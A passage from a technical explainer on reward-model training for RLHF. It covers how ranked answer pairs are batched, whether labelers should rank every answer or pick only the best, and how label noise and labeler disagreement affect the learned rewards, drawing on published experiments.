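| 2,304 shuffled pairs | 519 | 1/2,304 | 4,608 |
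| 64 grouped prompts | 519 | 1/2,304 | 576 |

If OpenAI kept the batch size at 64 but counted pairs instead of prompts, the shuffled run made 36 times as many updates. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, each pair would have had 36 times the effect on the weights. OpenAI used the Adam optimizer, which rescales the gradient so that the maximum step for each weight is about the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. How far a weight can move in one pass then depends mainly on the number of updates, so a weight could have moved up to 36 times as far in the shuffled run.

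A run like that might overfit even if no two pairs shared an answer. OpenAI's grouped training tolerated learning rate changes of up to 50%, and a factor of 36 is far outside that range. Ouyang and colleagues don't say whether they tuned the shuffled run separately or kept the number of updates equal.

Batches of 2,304 shuffled pairs would make a fairer comparison. Both runs would then have 519 updates, and every pair would have the same weight. The eight pairs that contain a given answer would still almost always fall into different updates, so overfitting in the shuffled run would be good evidence for OpenAI's explanation.

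### Equal weight for every prompt

Lambert agrees that shuffling correlated pairs causes overfitting, but he emphasizes that averaging gives each prompt equal weight, which in his view reduces overfitting to individual prompts.

Unequal weights waste some data. Suppose prompts had from four to nine ranked answers, with each number equally common. If all pairs counted equally, nine-answer prompts would contribute 31% of the loss and four-answer prompts only 5%, though each group would make up 17% of the prompts. By the usual formula for the effect of unequal weights, this is like losing about 22% of the prompts. The actual waste would be smaller, because this estimate leaves out the greater reliability of long rankings.

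A loss of that size seems too small to make a model overfit in one pass. A developer could also weight prompts equally without grouping their pairs, by shuffling the pairs and multiplying each loss by 1/36 if it came from a ranking of nine answers or 1/6 if it came from a ranking of four. Each answer would still appear in up to eight updates. If every prompt had nine answers, the prompts would already have equal weight, but shuffling the pairs would still repeat each answer across updates. Equal weighting is sensible, but it probably explains less of OpenAI's result than the repeated answers or the number of updates.

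### Less noise in each update

Statistical theory offers another possible reason to average over all pairs. In *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis study how to learn a rule that predicts which of two items is better, given independent items with known labels. Averaging a rule's errors over every possible pair gives an estimate of how often it gets a pair wrong. This average is called a U-statistic, and it has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate. Another option is to split the items into two halves and compare each item only once, but with four items this uses only two of the six pairs.

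Both estimates are right on average, but the one from all pairs varies less from sample to sample. Even so, Clémençon and colleagues' basic guarantee is the same for both. The learned rule's excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items, so the extra pairs don't count as extra data. Using all pairs has a proven advantage only under a further condition, roughly that rules with nearly the lowest possible error also behave nearly like the best rule. The excess error can then shrink faster than 1/√n.

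Their proof also shows why pairs that share items carry so little extra information. They split the average over all pairs into an average over single items and a negligible remainder that depends on how the items are combined. A large collection of overlapping pairs therefore behaves much like the smaller collection of items it came from.

This theory compares using all the pairs with using some of them. Both of OpenAI's runs used all of them, so they had drawn on the same information by the end of a pass, but their individual updates could still differ in noise. A ranking of nine equally good answers is equivalent to about 11 independent comparisons, so an update on 64 grouped prompts is about as precise as one on 700 independent comparisons, while an update on 64 shuffled pairs is only as precise as one on 64 independent comparisons.

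Shuffling gives the more precise update if both updates contain 2,304 pairs. The shuffled pairs would come almost entirely from different prompts, so they would be as informative as nearly 2,300 independent comparisons, over three times as many as the grouped pairs. They would also need eight times as many forward passes. Grouping therefore gives more precision for the same computation, but not for the same number of pairs. Reduced noise can help explain OpenAI's result only if the shuffled run used fairly small batches, and even then, noisy updates are not the same as overfitting.

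In other ranking problems, the main objection to using all pairs is the amount of computation. A million items form about 500 billion pairs, and *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026) calls the full calculation prohibitive at scale. A random sample can be enough, and *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) cites a 2016 result that sampling a number of pairs proportional to n preserves the 1/√n rate. Grouping the pairs avoids this problem in reward models, because the network runs once per answer and the 36 subtractions take almost no compute.

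### Evidence from other projects

Another project had the same difficulty. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a reward model that predicts how much people will agree with a written statement. Participants rated statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers formed every possible pair from the ratings, except pairs that differed by one point or less. This gave them 10,434 pairs for the final reward model, which they trained in batches of 8.

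They trained that model for less than one epoch, although they had trained their text-writing model for longer. They give the same reason as OpenAI, that using all combinations produces many correlated pairs that share candidates. Their finding that a full epoch was too long supports OpenAI's account of the problem, but they report no comparison with grouped training, so it doesn't show whether grouping helps.

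Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, addressed overfitting by discarding pairs that could be inferred from others. They trained a reward model on scientists' ratings of hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Each scientist rated five hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Five hypotheses form ten pairs, but six of these can be inferred from the four pairs that are neighbors in the ranking. With all ten pairs, training accuracy reached nearly 90% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, so they kept only the four neighboring pairs.

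That large gap fits the idea that repeated answers cause overfitting, since each answer appears four times in a pass with all ten pairs but 1.6 times on average with only the neighboring pairs. However, discarding six pairs in ten also reduces updates by 60% if the batch size stays the same. Bao and colleagues don't say how they batched the pairs or how many epochs they used, so we can't tell from their result whether grouping would have prevented the overfitting.

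The gap between 90% and 60% may also exaggerate the problem. Bao and colleagues removed inferable pairs from their main test set, which left mostly close comparisons, such as egg answers B and C. A training set with all ten pairs also contains easy ones, such as A and D. If they measured the 60% on the main test set, part of the gap reflects this difference in difficulty. Dropping the inferable pairs from training may have improved accuracy on new pairs only a little, since the model they chose settled at about 61% in a comparison of base models trained on the reduced data. But training and test accuracy were close in those later runs, so the memorization had largely disappeared.

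Their loss may have made the problem worse because it includes a margin, which the ordinary pairwise loss does not. The preferred hypothesis has to beat the other by an amount that grows with the difference between their ratings. In the basic setting, a pair rated 9 and 2 has a margin of 7, and the loss stays high until the scores differ by more than 7 points. Inferable pairs usually have larger rating differences than neighboring ones, so including them would push the scores further apart.

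The theory that training only on neighboring pairs gives the wrong scores applies to unlimited data. A biased method can do better when data are scarce, so Bao and colleagues' choice does not necessarily conflict with the theory. Their result is a reason not to assume that every additional pair helps. OpenAI's result is about a separate issue, how to batch the pairs a developer has decided to use.

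In *Cheems*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) slightly modified OpenAI's approach to fit the available memory. They trained Chinese-language reward models on a dataset with about five answers per prompt. Their program puts all the answers to a prompt in one batch if there is room, and moves any that don't fit to later batches. No answer appears twice in a pass, but the model never compares answers in different batches.

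Splitting a prompt's answers across batches can lose many pairs. If a batch had room for only three of the egg answers, D would move to the next batch alone, and all three of its pairs would be lost. If nine answers were split into groups of five and four, only 16 of their 36 pairs would remain. Wen and colleagues accepted this loss because their method avoids repeating answers and saves forward passes. They cite InstructGPT for the claim about overfitting and didn't test it. They also added a penalty on the squared scores, which is another way to limit overconfidence.

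The finished model in *Cheems* scored 0.657 on the paper's own benchmark, compared with 0.535 for the best existing reward model. The experiments indicate that much of this improvement came from the data. For example, training on labels from GPT-4o alone gave 0.549, and filtering those labels with a reward model trained on human judgments raised the score to 0.632. The batching method was the same throughout, so the results show that grouping is compatible with good performance but not how much it contributes.

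No one appears to have published a comparison of shuffled and grouped training that holds the pairs, the number of updates and the weights equal. The best direct evidence is OpenAI's 2022 report. It is credible because OpenAI had both models and saw a clear difference on held-out data, and because the explanation fits what other projects have found about repeated training. But the advantage of grouping might shrink considerably against a shuffled run with larger batches or a lower learning rate.

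### Several answers in one sequence

Some developers go further and put all the answers to a prompt into a single text. Meta did this for the reward model described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its labelers compared two answers and sometimes edited the better one to improve it, which gave a ranking of two or three answers. For training, Meta wrote the prompt once, added the answers after it in random order, and ran the network over the whole sequence.

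Scoring several answers in one sequence saves computation because the network reads the prompt and any earlier conversation only once. Meta's examples averaged about 1,042 tokens, including 284 for the answer. At those lengths, scoring two answers together requires about 36% fewer tokens than scoring them separately, and scoring three requires about 48% fewer. Meta calls the method an approximation to separate scoring. It reports that the method made training more efficient without reducing accuracy, but gives no figures for this comparison.

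Meta's result has little bearing on shuffling the pairs. Meta compared two ways of scoring answers, and a developer can use either one with all the answers to a prompt in the same update. Two answers form only one pair, so neither can reappear within an epoch. With three answers, each is in two pairs, so it could reappear only once.

*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for questions about images and videos. A separator is placed between answers, and the reward model computes a score at the last token of each answer. The vector at that token can include information from everything earlier in the sequence, so the scores of later answers can depend on the answers before them. Training raises the score of the best answer relative to all the others.

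To compare joint and separate scoring, the researchers trained both kinds of reward model on the same 73,000 examples. With the base model Molmo2-4B, joint scoring averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks and separate scoring averaged 54.0%. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the gap was much smaller, 65.1% to 63.0%. Separate scoring with Qwen3-VL-4B did better on all three tests that compare two answers about an image, while joint scoring did better on the two tests that require picking the best of four answers, by 9 points on images and 7 on videos.

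The comparison doesn't isolate grouping, because joint scoring also changes the loss and gives the network rival answers as input. The large difference between the two base models suggests that the benefit depends on how well a network uses those answers. Yang and colleagues also trained for three epochs, so putting every answer into one sequence evidently didn't limit them to a single pass.

The speed gain is more consistent. Scoring four answers about a video jointly was up to 3.9 times as fast as scoring them separately, because the network processed the video only once. Joint scoring was about twice as fast for four answers about an image, where the answers make up more of the sequence.

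Joint scoring loses a useful property of ordinary reward models, which give an answer the same score whatever it is compared with. In a joint sequence, egg answer A might score 2 after D and 1.5 after B. Yang and colleagues shuffle the answers during training to make the model less likely to favor a position, but the score can still depend on which other answers are present.

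## Should labelers rank every answer or only pick the best?

A labeler who has read four answers can rank them all or pick only the best. Ziegler and colleagues asked only for the best in 2019, so their labels don't record how the other three compared with one another. Picking the best is easier than ranking but provides less information. It can also lead a reward model to give the highest score to a kind of answer that most people don't want.

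### What one choice tells the model

Ziegler and colleagues' loss applies the softmax function to the four scores, which is the first step of the Plackett-Luce model without the later ones:

probability that A is picked = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C) + e^r(D))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the answer the labeler picked. With the egg answers scored 2, 1, 0.5 and -0.5, the model gives answer A a 60% chance of being picked, and the loss is 0.51 if the labeler picks it. With equal scores, every answer has a 25% chance and the loss is 1.39.

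If all four answers start with equal scores, picking A as the best pushes its score up with a strength of 0.75 and pushes the scores of B, C and D down with a strength of 0.25 each. The label doesn't distinguish B from D, although D would leave the egg almost raw. With the scores in the running example, the downward pushes are 0.22 for B, 0.13 for C and 0.05 for D, so the second-best answer is pushed down most because its score is closest to A's. The model can learn that D is worse than B only from other prompts, where answers like B are sometimes picked and answers like D aren't.

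If all outcomes are equally likely, picking the best of four answers gives 2 bits of information and three pairwise comparisons, while a full ranking gives 4.6 bits and six comparisons. With nine answers, picking only the best gives 3.2 bits and eight comparisons, while a full ranking gives 18.5 bits and 36 comparisons.

A more practical measure is the number of independent comparisons that would estimate the scores equally precisely. If all the answers are equally good and labelers follow the Plackett-Luce model, a best-only label is worth 2(K - 1)/K independent comparisons, which is 1.5 with four answers, 1.8 with nine, and always less than two. With the whole-ranking loss, a full ranking is worth 3.8 comparisons with four answers and 12.3 with nine.

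*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) also found that learning from full rankings worked better than learning from best-only choices, in an experiment on a driving task and a simulated lunar lander. The experiment used 25 questions, each offering three or five options. The advantage was significant for both numbers of options, and rankings of three worked as well as best-only choices from five.

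### When similar answers split the vote

The softmax loss relies on Luce's choice axiom, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the odds of choosing one answer over another don't depend on what other answers the labeler sees. That assumption fails when similar answers split the votes of the people who like them.

Suppose 60% of people who ask about boiling an egg want an informative answer with clear steps and 40% want a concise answer that gives only the time. A labeler picks the best of three informative answers and one concise one. People who want steps have no preference among the three, so each informative answer is chosen 20% of the time and the concise answer is chosen 40% of the time.

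To match these choices, the model must score the concise answer 0.69 points (the logarithm of 2) above each of the others. It then predicts that 67% of people would prefer the concise answer to an informative one, but the true figure is 40%. More labels of the same kind don't help, because the model already fits the choices perfectly.

When there are three similar answers and one different one, more than 75% of people must prefer the similar kind for it to score highest. With eight similar answers and one different one, the share must be more than 89%.

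Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, prove a general version for two kinds of answer and two groups of people, where each group prefers one kind and likes all answers of that kind equally. Given enough data, best-only training favors the minority's preferred kind if the majority's share of people is smaller than the average share of answers that are of the majority's preferred kind, counting only sets that contain both kinds. If a language model writes the majority's preferred kind 80% of the time, 66% of people must prefer that kind for training to favor it when labelers see four answers, and 77% when they see nine. With two answers, a bare majority is enough, because a set containing both kinds always has one of each.

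A language model that already writes mostly popular answers therefore makes the problem worse. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, 60% of people preferred one kind of answer, and the starting model wrote that kind 80% of the time. Policies trained on pairs learned to write the popular kind, but those trained on choices from larger sets learned to write the other kind almost exclusively. The same happened with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model.

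### A test with a real reward model

Xu and colleagues also trained reward models built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The only prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually replied with a short "no", while GPT-4 added background. There were two training sets of 800 questions each, one with a single answer from each model and the other with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers per question.

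GPT-4 also labeled the answers. Xu and colleagues instructed it to choose a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time, and it picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both training sets. They then tested the reward models on 1,000 new pairs, each with one answer of each kind.

The reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the test choices, which is close to the best possible result because about 30% of the choices went to the less popular kind of answer. The model trained on four-answer choices predicted fewer than 50%, worse than guessing, and tended to give the GPT-3.5 answers higher scores. This fits the arithmetic above, since three similar answers need 75% support to match a single different one, and the more popular kind had only about 70%.

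The experiment is good evidence that the effect can occur in a trained network, but it doesn't show how often the effect occurs in ordinary data, because Xu and colleagues chose the three-to-one mix themselves and the simulated labeler had just two sharply different tastes. They report similar results for other prompts but present figures for only one.

### Do full rankings solve the problem?

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairs might make training more robust, though they didn't test this. In the egg example, it makes no difference. Each person who picks the concise answer produces three pairs in its favor, one against each informative answer. Each person who picks an informative answer produces only one pair against the concise answer. Out of 100 people, the 40 who want a concise answer produce 120 pairs in its favor and the other 60 produce 60 pairs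 against it, so the concise answer still wins two thirds of these pairs.

Full rankings include the missing pairs. The 60 people who want steps put the concise answer last, so it loses three pairs in each of their rankings, or 180 in total. It wins three pairs in each of the other 40 rankings, or 120 in total. The ratio of losses to wins is therefore 60 to 40, which is correct.

Marking only the best and worst answers gives the same result. If someone who wants steps marks the concise answer as worst, the label implies that all three informative answers beat it. The table shows what a model would learn from each kind of label in this example.

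| Label | Loss | Predicted preference for an informative answer over the concise one |
|---|---|---|
| Best only | Softmax | 33% |
| Best only | Pairwise | 33% |
| Best and worst | Pairwise | 60% |
| Full ranking | Pairwise | 60% |
| Full ranking | Whole-ranking | 71% |

The whole-ranking loss orders the answers correctly but overstates the size of the majority, because it also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The pairwise loss recovers the true majority of 60%.

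Pairwise training also has trouble with near-copies. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a near-copy of one answer can significantly change the scores, even if the data contain plenty of comparisons of every pair. The training loss ranks answers by Borda count, so adding a copy makes every win or defeat against the original count twice.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to B, 50% prefer A to C, and 65% prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 55% and B's is 52.5%, so A scores highest. Adding a near-copy of C lowers A's average to 53.3% and raises B's to 56.7%, which puts B first even though people's preferences among A, B, and C haven't changed.

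Procaccia and colleagues reproduced the effect with descriptions of Paris. A language model simulated labelers who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions that mentioned romance scored highest at first, but descriptions that mentioned art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies to the data. Giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others kept the scores roughly stable. This was also a constructed case with one prompt, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

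### How much longer does a ranking take?

No one appears to have published measurements of how a labeler's time or consistency changes with K, but counting comparisons gives a rough idea of the effort. A labeler who compares two answers at a time can find the best of four in three comparisons and rank all four in at most five. The table also includes labels that mark the best and worst answers.

| Label | Comparisons needed, 4 answers | Pairs implied, 4 answers | Comparisons needed, 9 answers | Pairs implied, 9 answers |
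|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Best and worst | 4 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| Full ranking | 5 | 6 | 19 | 36 |

By this count, ranking nine answers takes 2.4 times as many comparisons as picking the best of them, but the ranking is worth almost seven times as much in the simplest case. Ranking has a larger advantage if labelers spend most of their time reading, because they have to read all nine answers either way.

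One measurement suggests that reading and thinking take most of a labeler's time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), labelers compared pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult questions. They took 419 seconds on average to choose the better answer, and 455 seconds, only 9% longer, when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. Ranking is a different task from marking passages, but the result makes it plausible that people who have already read texts carefully can give much more detail about them in little extra time.

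Labeling times vary widely between projects. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites another project's cost of $0.67 per preference label.

Ziegler and colleagues used four texts so that labelers would read the prompt once for several answers. This helps more when the prompt is long relative to the answers. For their style tasks, a prompt had 32 to 64 tokens and each continuation had 24. A best-of-four label then requires about 1.5 times as much reading as a pair and, in the simplest case, gives 1.5 times as much information, so the information per word is about the same. With a 1,000-word article and 100-word summaries, four answers require only 17% more reading than two, and the best-only label gives 29% more information per word. A full ranking of the four summaries would give over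 three times as much information per word as a pair.

These figures don't account for how hard the comparisons are. Answers in the middle of a ranking are often close in quality, so labelers may have to guess their order. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 59% when they had called it slightly better. The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is small enough that chance could explain it.

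### Do the middle positions matter?

A reward model that will only pick the best of many answers may not need to rank the mediocre ones accurately. Sun and colleagues had an existing reward model score ten answers to each prompt, then trained new reward models on the two answers with the middle scores. Training on these pairs often didn't improve the answers the new models selected, and more varied pairs worked better.

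Comparisons that include worse answers can also be useful. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) studies which pairs to label when the budget is fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of features. Comparing two excellent answers with nearly the same features gives almost no information about the weights. Comparing one of them with a very different answer gives more, even if that answer is worse, and so helps the model recognize good answers to other prompts.

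Developers who train policies directly on preferences often keep only the answers with the highest and lowest rewards. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) finds that, for DPO, the rejected answer should instead have a reward about two standard deviations below the average. As the number of samples grows, the worst answer falls further below that level. The paper's method therefore takes the best of all the samples as the preferred answer and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one, and performance improves as the number of samples grows.

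*DCRM* (2025) likewise replaces the largest reward difference with a measure of how useful a pair is, after finding that higher values of this measure go with better training results. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps up to four pairs per prompt, those with the largest reward differences, but lets each answer appear in at most two of them to prevent the policy from overfitting. In the egg example, that limit would rule out pairing A with all three of B, C and D.

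All three methods choose pairs from answers that a program has already scored. A developer who pays human labelers can do something similar by having them mark only the best and worst answers. With four answers, this leaves out only the comparison between the middle two, B and C, which is probably the least reliable. Leaving it out may slightly bias the scores, as dropping a tie between B and C does. A full ranking avoids this bias and lets the developer decide later which pairs to use.

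### More prompts or more answers per prompt?

A fixed budget can pay for many prompts with a few answers each or fewer prompts with more answers. Most experiments favor more prompts. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) tested reward models trained on up to 11,000 math questions with 5 to 40 solutions each. More questions and more solutions both helped, but training sets with more questions consistently gave better results than others of the same size. The gap widened when the reward models had more solutions to choose from.

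*Tulu 3* (2024) tested the effect of taking more pairs from the same answers. The researchers had about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and trained policies by DPO on 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs, the last being nearly all of the six possible pairs per prompt. The extra pairs brought no significant gain overall and slightly worse results on three tests, while adding new prompts did help. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that adding new answers to repeated prompts also slightly worsened DPO results for the Ling models.

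A similar pattern appears in search engines. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) kept the number of labels roughly constant while comparing one relevant passage for every query with two for half the queries, three for a third, and four for a quarter. Covering more queries put relevant passages nearer the top of the results.

However, *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) found that, for the same number of annotations, longer rankings improved policies' reward model scores more than additional prompts did. The benefit was larger for a method that learns from the whole ranking than for ordinary training on good answers. The paper contrasts this approach with that of Meta's Llama 2 developers, who used two answers per prompt to cover as many prompts as possible.

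Neither result shows whether human labelers should rank every answer, because none of these comparisons measured labelers' time. Six pairs from one ranking are less informative than six pairs from different prompts, but they take much less reading. The *Tulu 3* result is a reason not to estimate a dataset's value by counting pairs, but it isn't a reason to record only the best answer once a labeler has read all four.

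*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyzes how to divide computation between new prompts and more answers per prompt when sampling answers during policy training. Labelers face a similar trade-off. If the computation shared by all answers to a prompt is no more than the computation for one answer, most of the budget should go to new prompts. If the shared computation is much larger, the best number of answers per prompt grows with the two-thirds power of the ratio of shared computation to computation per answer. For example, when that ratio is eight times as large, the best number of answers is only four times as large.

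Theory also offers qualified support for longer rankings. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) report in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that earlier performance guarantees did not improve with longer rankings and sometimes got worse. According to Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Lee and colleagues proved that longer rankings can reduce the amount of data needed if the developer chooses informative sets of answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, splitting the rankings into pairs worked better than using the whole-ranking loss.

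Katkuri and colleagues compared rankings of three, four and five images, using a vision-language model instead of human labelers. The model ranked images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to completing its task. In each of three tasks, at least one ranking length did about as well as the competing methods or better, and the best setting reached an average success rate of 86%. Picking the best of three lengths after seeing the results somewhat favors rankings. Katkuri and colleagues did not assume that longer rankings were better, because a longer list is more likely to contain images that are hard to tell apart.

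More answers per prompt can also help when developers test a reward model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) simulated labelers who sorted answers through noisy pairwise comparisons. For the same number of comparisons, test sets with more answers per prompt better predicted how well a reward model would pick the best of many answers. The benefit faded quickly as the number of answers grew, and the extra answers did not significantly improve predictions of PPO training results.

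## How noisy are human rankings, and what does the noise do?

Careful people often rank the same answers differently. One labeler may make a slip, such as misreading the boiling time in egg answer D and ranking it first. Two labelers may have different tastes, such as one wanting clear steps and the other only a number. Or the answers may be so close, as B and C are, that the labeler is partly guessing. On a second look, the labeler would correct the slip, keep the same taste and perhaps guess differently. All three count as label noise, because another careful labeler, or the same one on reflection, might have given a different label. Most datasets record only the label, so agreement rates don't separate the three.

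### How often do labelers agree?

Ziegler and colleagues gave 5% of their four-way choices to five labelers each, and two of the authors also answered 100 of these questions. The two authors picked the same text about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. According to the main text, they agreed with the hired labelers on 38% of positive-style choices and 46% of summary choices. A table in the appendix instead lists 38% and 46% as the agreement between labelers, and 44% and 38% as the agreement between authors and labelers.

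Agreement rates for four-way choices look low partly because there are more ways to disagree. If the egg scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and -0.5 were true and labelers followed the Plackett-Luce model, two labelers would pick the same best answer 43% of the time but agree on 67% of pairs.

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, labelers compared two summaries at a time and agreed with each other 72% of the time. Their agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least skilled labelers on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the most skilled on the easiest. The researchers agreed with each other on 65% of the hardest pairs, 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of pairs they had discussed. The 95% figure suggests that many disagreements arose because one person had overlooked something, though people who discuss a choice may also give way to each other.

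The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired from the same suppliers but not given the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is a reason not to treat high agreement as proof of careful work, since labelers who all rely on the same simple rule will also agree.

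Newer projects report similar levels of agreement. In *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs when they could also call a tie. Language models labeling the same pairs agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of conversations about dementia care. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On pairs with a clearer winner, kappa was 0.78. For comparison, 73% agreement between two equally common labels corresponds to a kappa of 0.46.

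People also disagree with themselves. In the small repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same answer both times in 68% of comparisons. That is lower than the agreement between different InstructGPT labelers, though participants could also answer "about the same", which gave them another way to be inconsistent. Lasting differences of taste can't explain this inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched public datasets for cases where one labeler scored two very similar prompts and answers at least 15 points apart. The typical labeler routinely did this, so removing a few careless people would not eliminate the problem.

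### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each labeler finds it with the same probability a, independently of the others. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 - a)²

An agreement rate of 73% then means that each label is right about 84% of the time. Even a reward model that ordered every pair correctly would match only about 84% of the held-out labels, which limits the accuracy developers can measure. This limit is higher than the agreement rate because an error by either labeler can make two labelers disagree, while a perfect model disagrees with a label only when that label is wrong.

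The cap is lower if some pairs are harder than others. In the extreme case, labelers would always be right about 46% of pairs and guess on the other 54%. They would still agree 73% of the time, since guesses match half the time, but no model could predict more than 73% of the labels. Any other mix of easy and hard pairs puts the cap between 73% and 84%.

A result from OpenAI's summarization project helps narrow this range. Taking the majority choice of three labelers, instead of one labeler's choice, raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%. If errors were equally likely on every pair, the calculation above predicts a rise to 78%. If all disagreement came from guessing on exact ties, a majority vote wouldn't raise agreement at all. The result is closer to the first prediction, which suggests a cap toward the top of the range. However, it can't distinguish mistakes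 from differences in taste. The figures would be the same if, on every pair, 83% of people sincerely preferred one answer and 17% preferred the other.

The InstructGPT reward models matched 72.4% of the choices made by labelers who had supplied their training data, almost exactly the rate at which labelers matched each other. If labelers are equally likely to err on every pair, the models ordered about 83% of pairs correctly, which makes them about as reliable as one labeler and leaves room for improvement. If labelers disagree only because they guess on some pairs, the models had already reached the highest possible match rate. Ouyang and colleagues' figures don't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

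Ouyang and colleagues also used this experiment to test how much labelers' individual tastes matter. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group with three random seeds. Accuracy was 69.6% on the groups left out, 2.8 points lower than on the labelers in the training data, so individual labelers' habits seem to explain only a small part of what the models learned. But all the labelers had the same written instructions and shared a chat room. If they also shared a mistaken habit, a model that learned it would have done well on every group, so neither this test nor the agreement rate can detect such a habit.

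### One slip, several wrong pairs

Mistakenly putting egg answer D first gives the ranking D, A, B, C, with three of the six pairs wrong. Moving an answer reverses one pair for each answer it passes, so swapping two neighbors reverses one pair, and moving the last of nine answers to the top reverses eight of the 36 pairs.

At the scores in the running example, this slip raises the mean loss for the ranking from 0.264 to 1.10. The correct ranking would push D's score down with a strength of 0.088, but the wrong one pushes it up at 0.41, nearly five times as hard.

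The wrong ranking still looks consistent because it contains no circle, such as A over B, B over D and D over A. If different labelers had judged the six pairs separately, each with an 84% chance of being right, all three of D's pairs would have come out wrong only 0.4% of the time. Other errors would be common, but many would be detectable, because six such labels have a 37% chance of containing at least one circle.

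Contradictions also limit how far the scores can spread. Suppose separate labelers get five of the six egg pairs right but put D above A. No set of scores can satisfy all six labels, and the loss is lowest when A and B both score 1.1 points above C and D. The ranking D, A, B, C contains no contradiction, so further training on it would keep widening the gap between D's score and the others.

Errors are therefore less likely to cancel out across 36 pairs from one ranking than across 36 pairs judged separately. Ranking can still be the better choice overall, because separate pairs require much more reading, and a labeler who sees all four answers together may notice that D's boiling time is out of line.

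### Adding noise on purpose

Nobody knows which human labels are wrong, so researchers study the effect of errors by treating a set of labels as correct and changing some of them. Afsharrad and colleagues did this with a human dataset that records preferences on seven levels, from significantly worse to significantly better. In one set of runs, they replaced some labels with a random level. In another, they moved labels one level up or down at random. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

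| Share of labels changed | Random level, RewardBench | Random level, RM-Bench | One-level shift, RewardBench | One-level shift, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 80.4 | 65.5 | 82.8 | 67.3 |
| 50% | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.9 | 66.9 |
| 75% | 72.2 | 59.7 | 80.8 | 65.5 |
| 100% | 53.2 | 45.2 | 84.6 | 64.7 |

With half the labels random, the reward model still got 75.7% of RewardBench right. This is partly because a random level reverses a clear preference only three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of the clear preferences and turns another 7% into ties. Accuracy fell by only two points on the safety questions, but from 80% to 62% on the reasoning questions.

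The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Shifting every label gave a RewardBench score almost four points higher than shifting three quarters of them, and there is no reason more noise should help.

Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-level changes "systematic shift noise" and conclude that their method is robust to systematic errors. But the direction of each shift is random, so the shifts largely cancel out. A one-level shift can strengthen or weaken a preference, or turn a slight one into a tie, but it can't reverse one. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when labelers consistently favor the wrong kind of answer.

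*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, used noise that depends on how close the answers are. A reward model with 70 billion parameters scored both answers in 300,000 pairs, and each label was then a random draw from the Bradley-Terry model. The draws changed 33.6% of the labels. Two labelers this noisy would agree at most 66% of the time, so this is more noise than OpenAI found among its human labelers.

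The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to pick the best of many answers. With and without noise, the true reward of the picked answers grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward models, this curve explained 99% of the variation without noise and 95% with it. These percentages measure only how well the curve fits, so they don't show how much the noise lowered the true reward.

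The pairwise logit loss assumes exactly this kind of noise, which carries information about how much better one response is than another. If labelers prefer A to B 73% of the time, the model can learn that A's reward is 1 higher than B's, while labels without noise would show only that A is better. A third of the labels can be "wrong" without distorting the rewards the model learns, as long as there are enough labels to average over.

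### Why random flips mostly shrink the gaps

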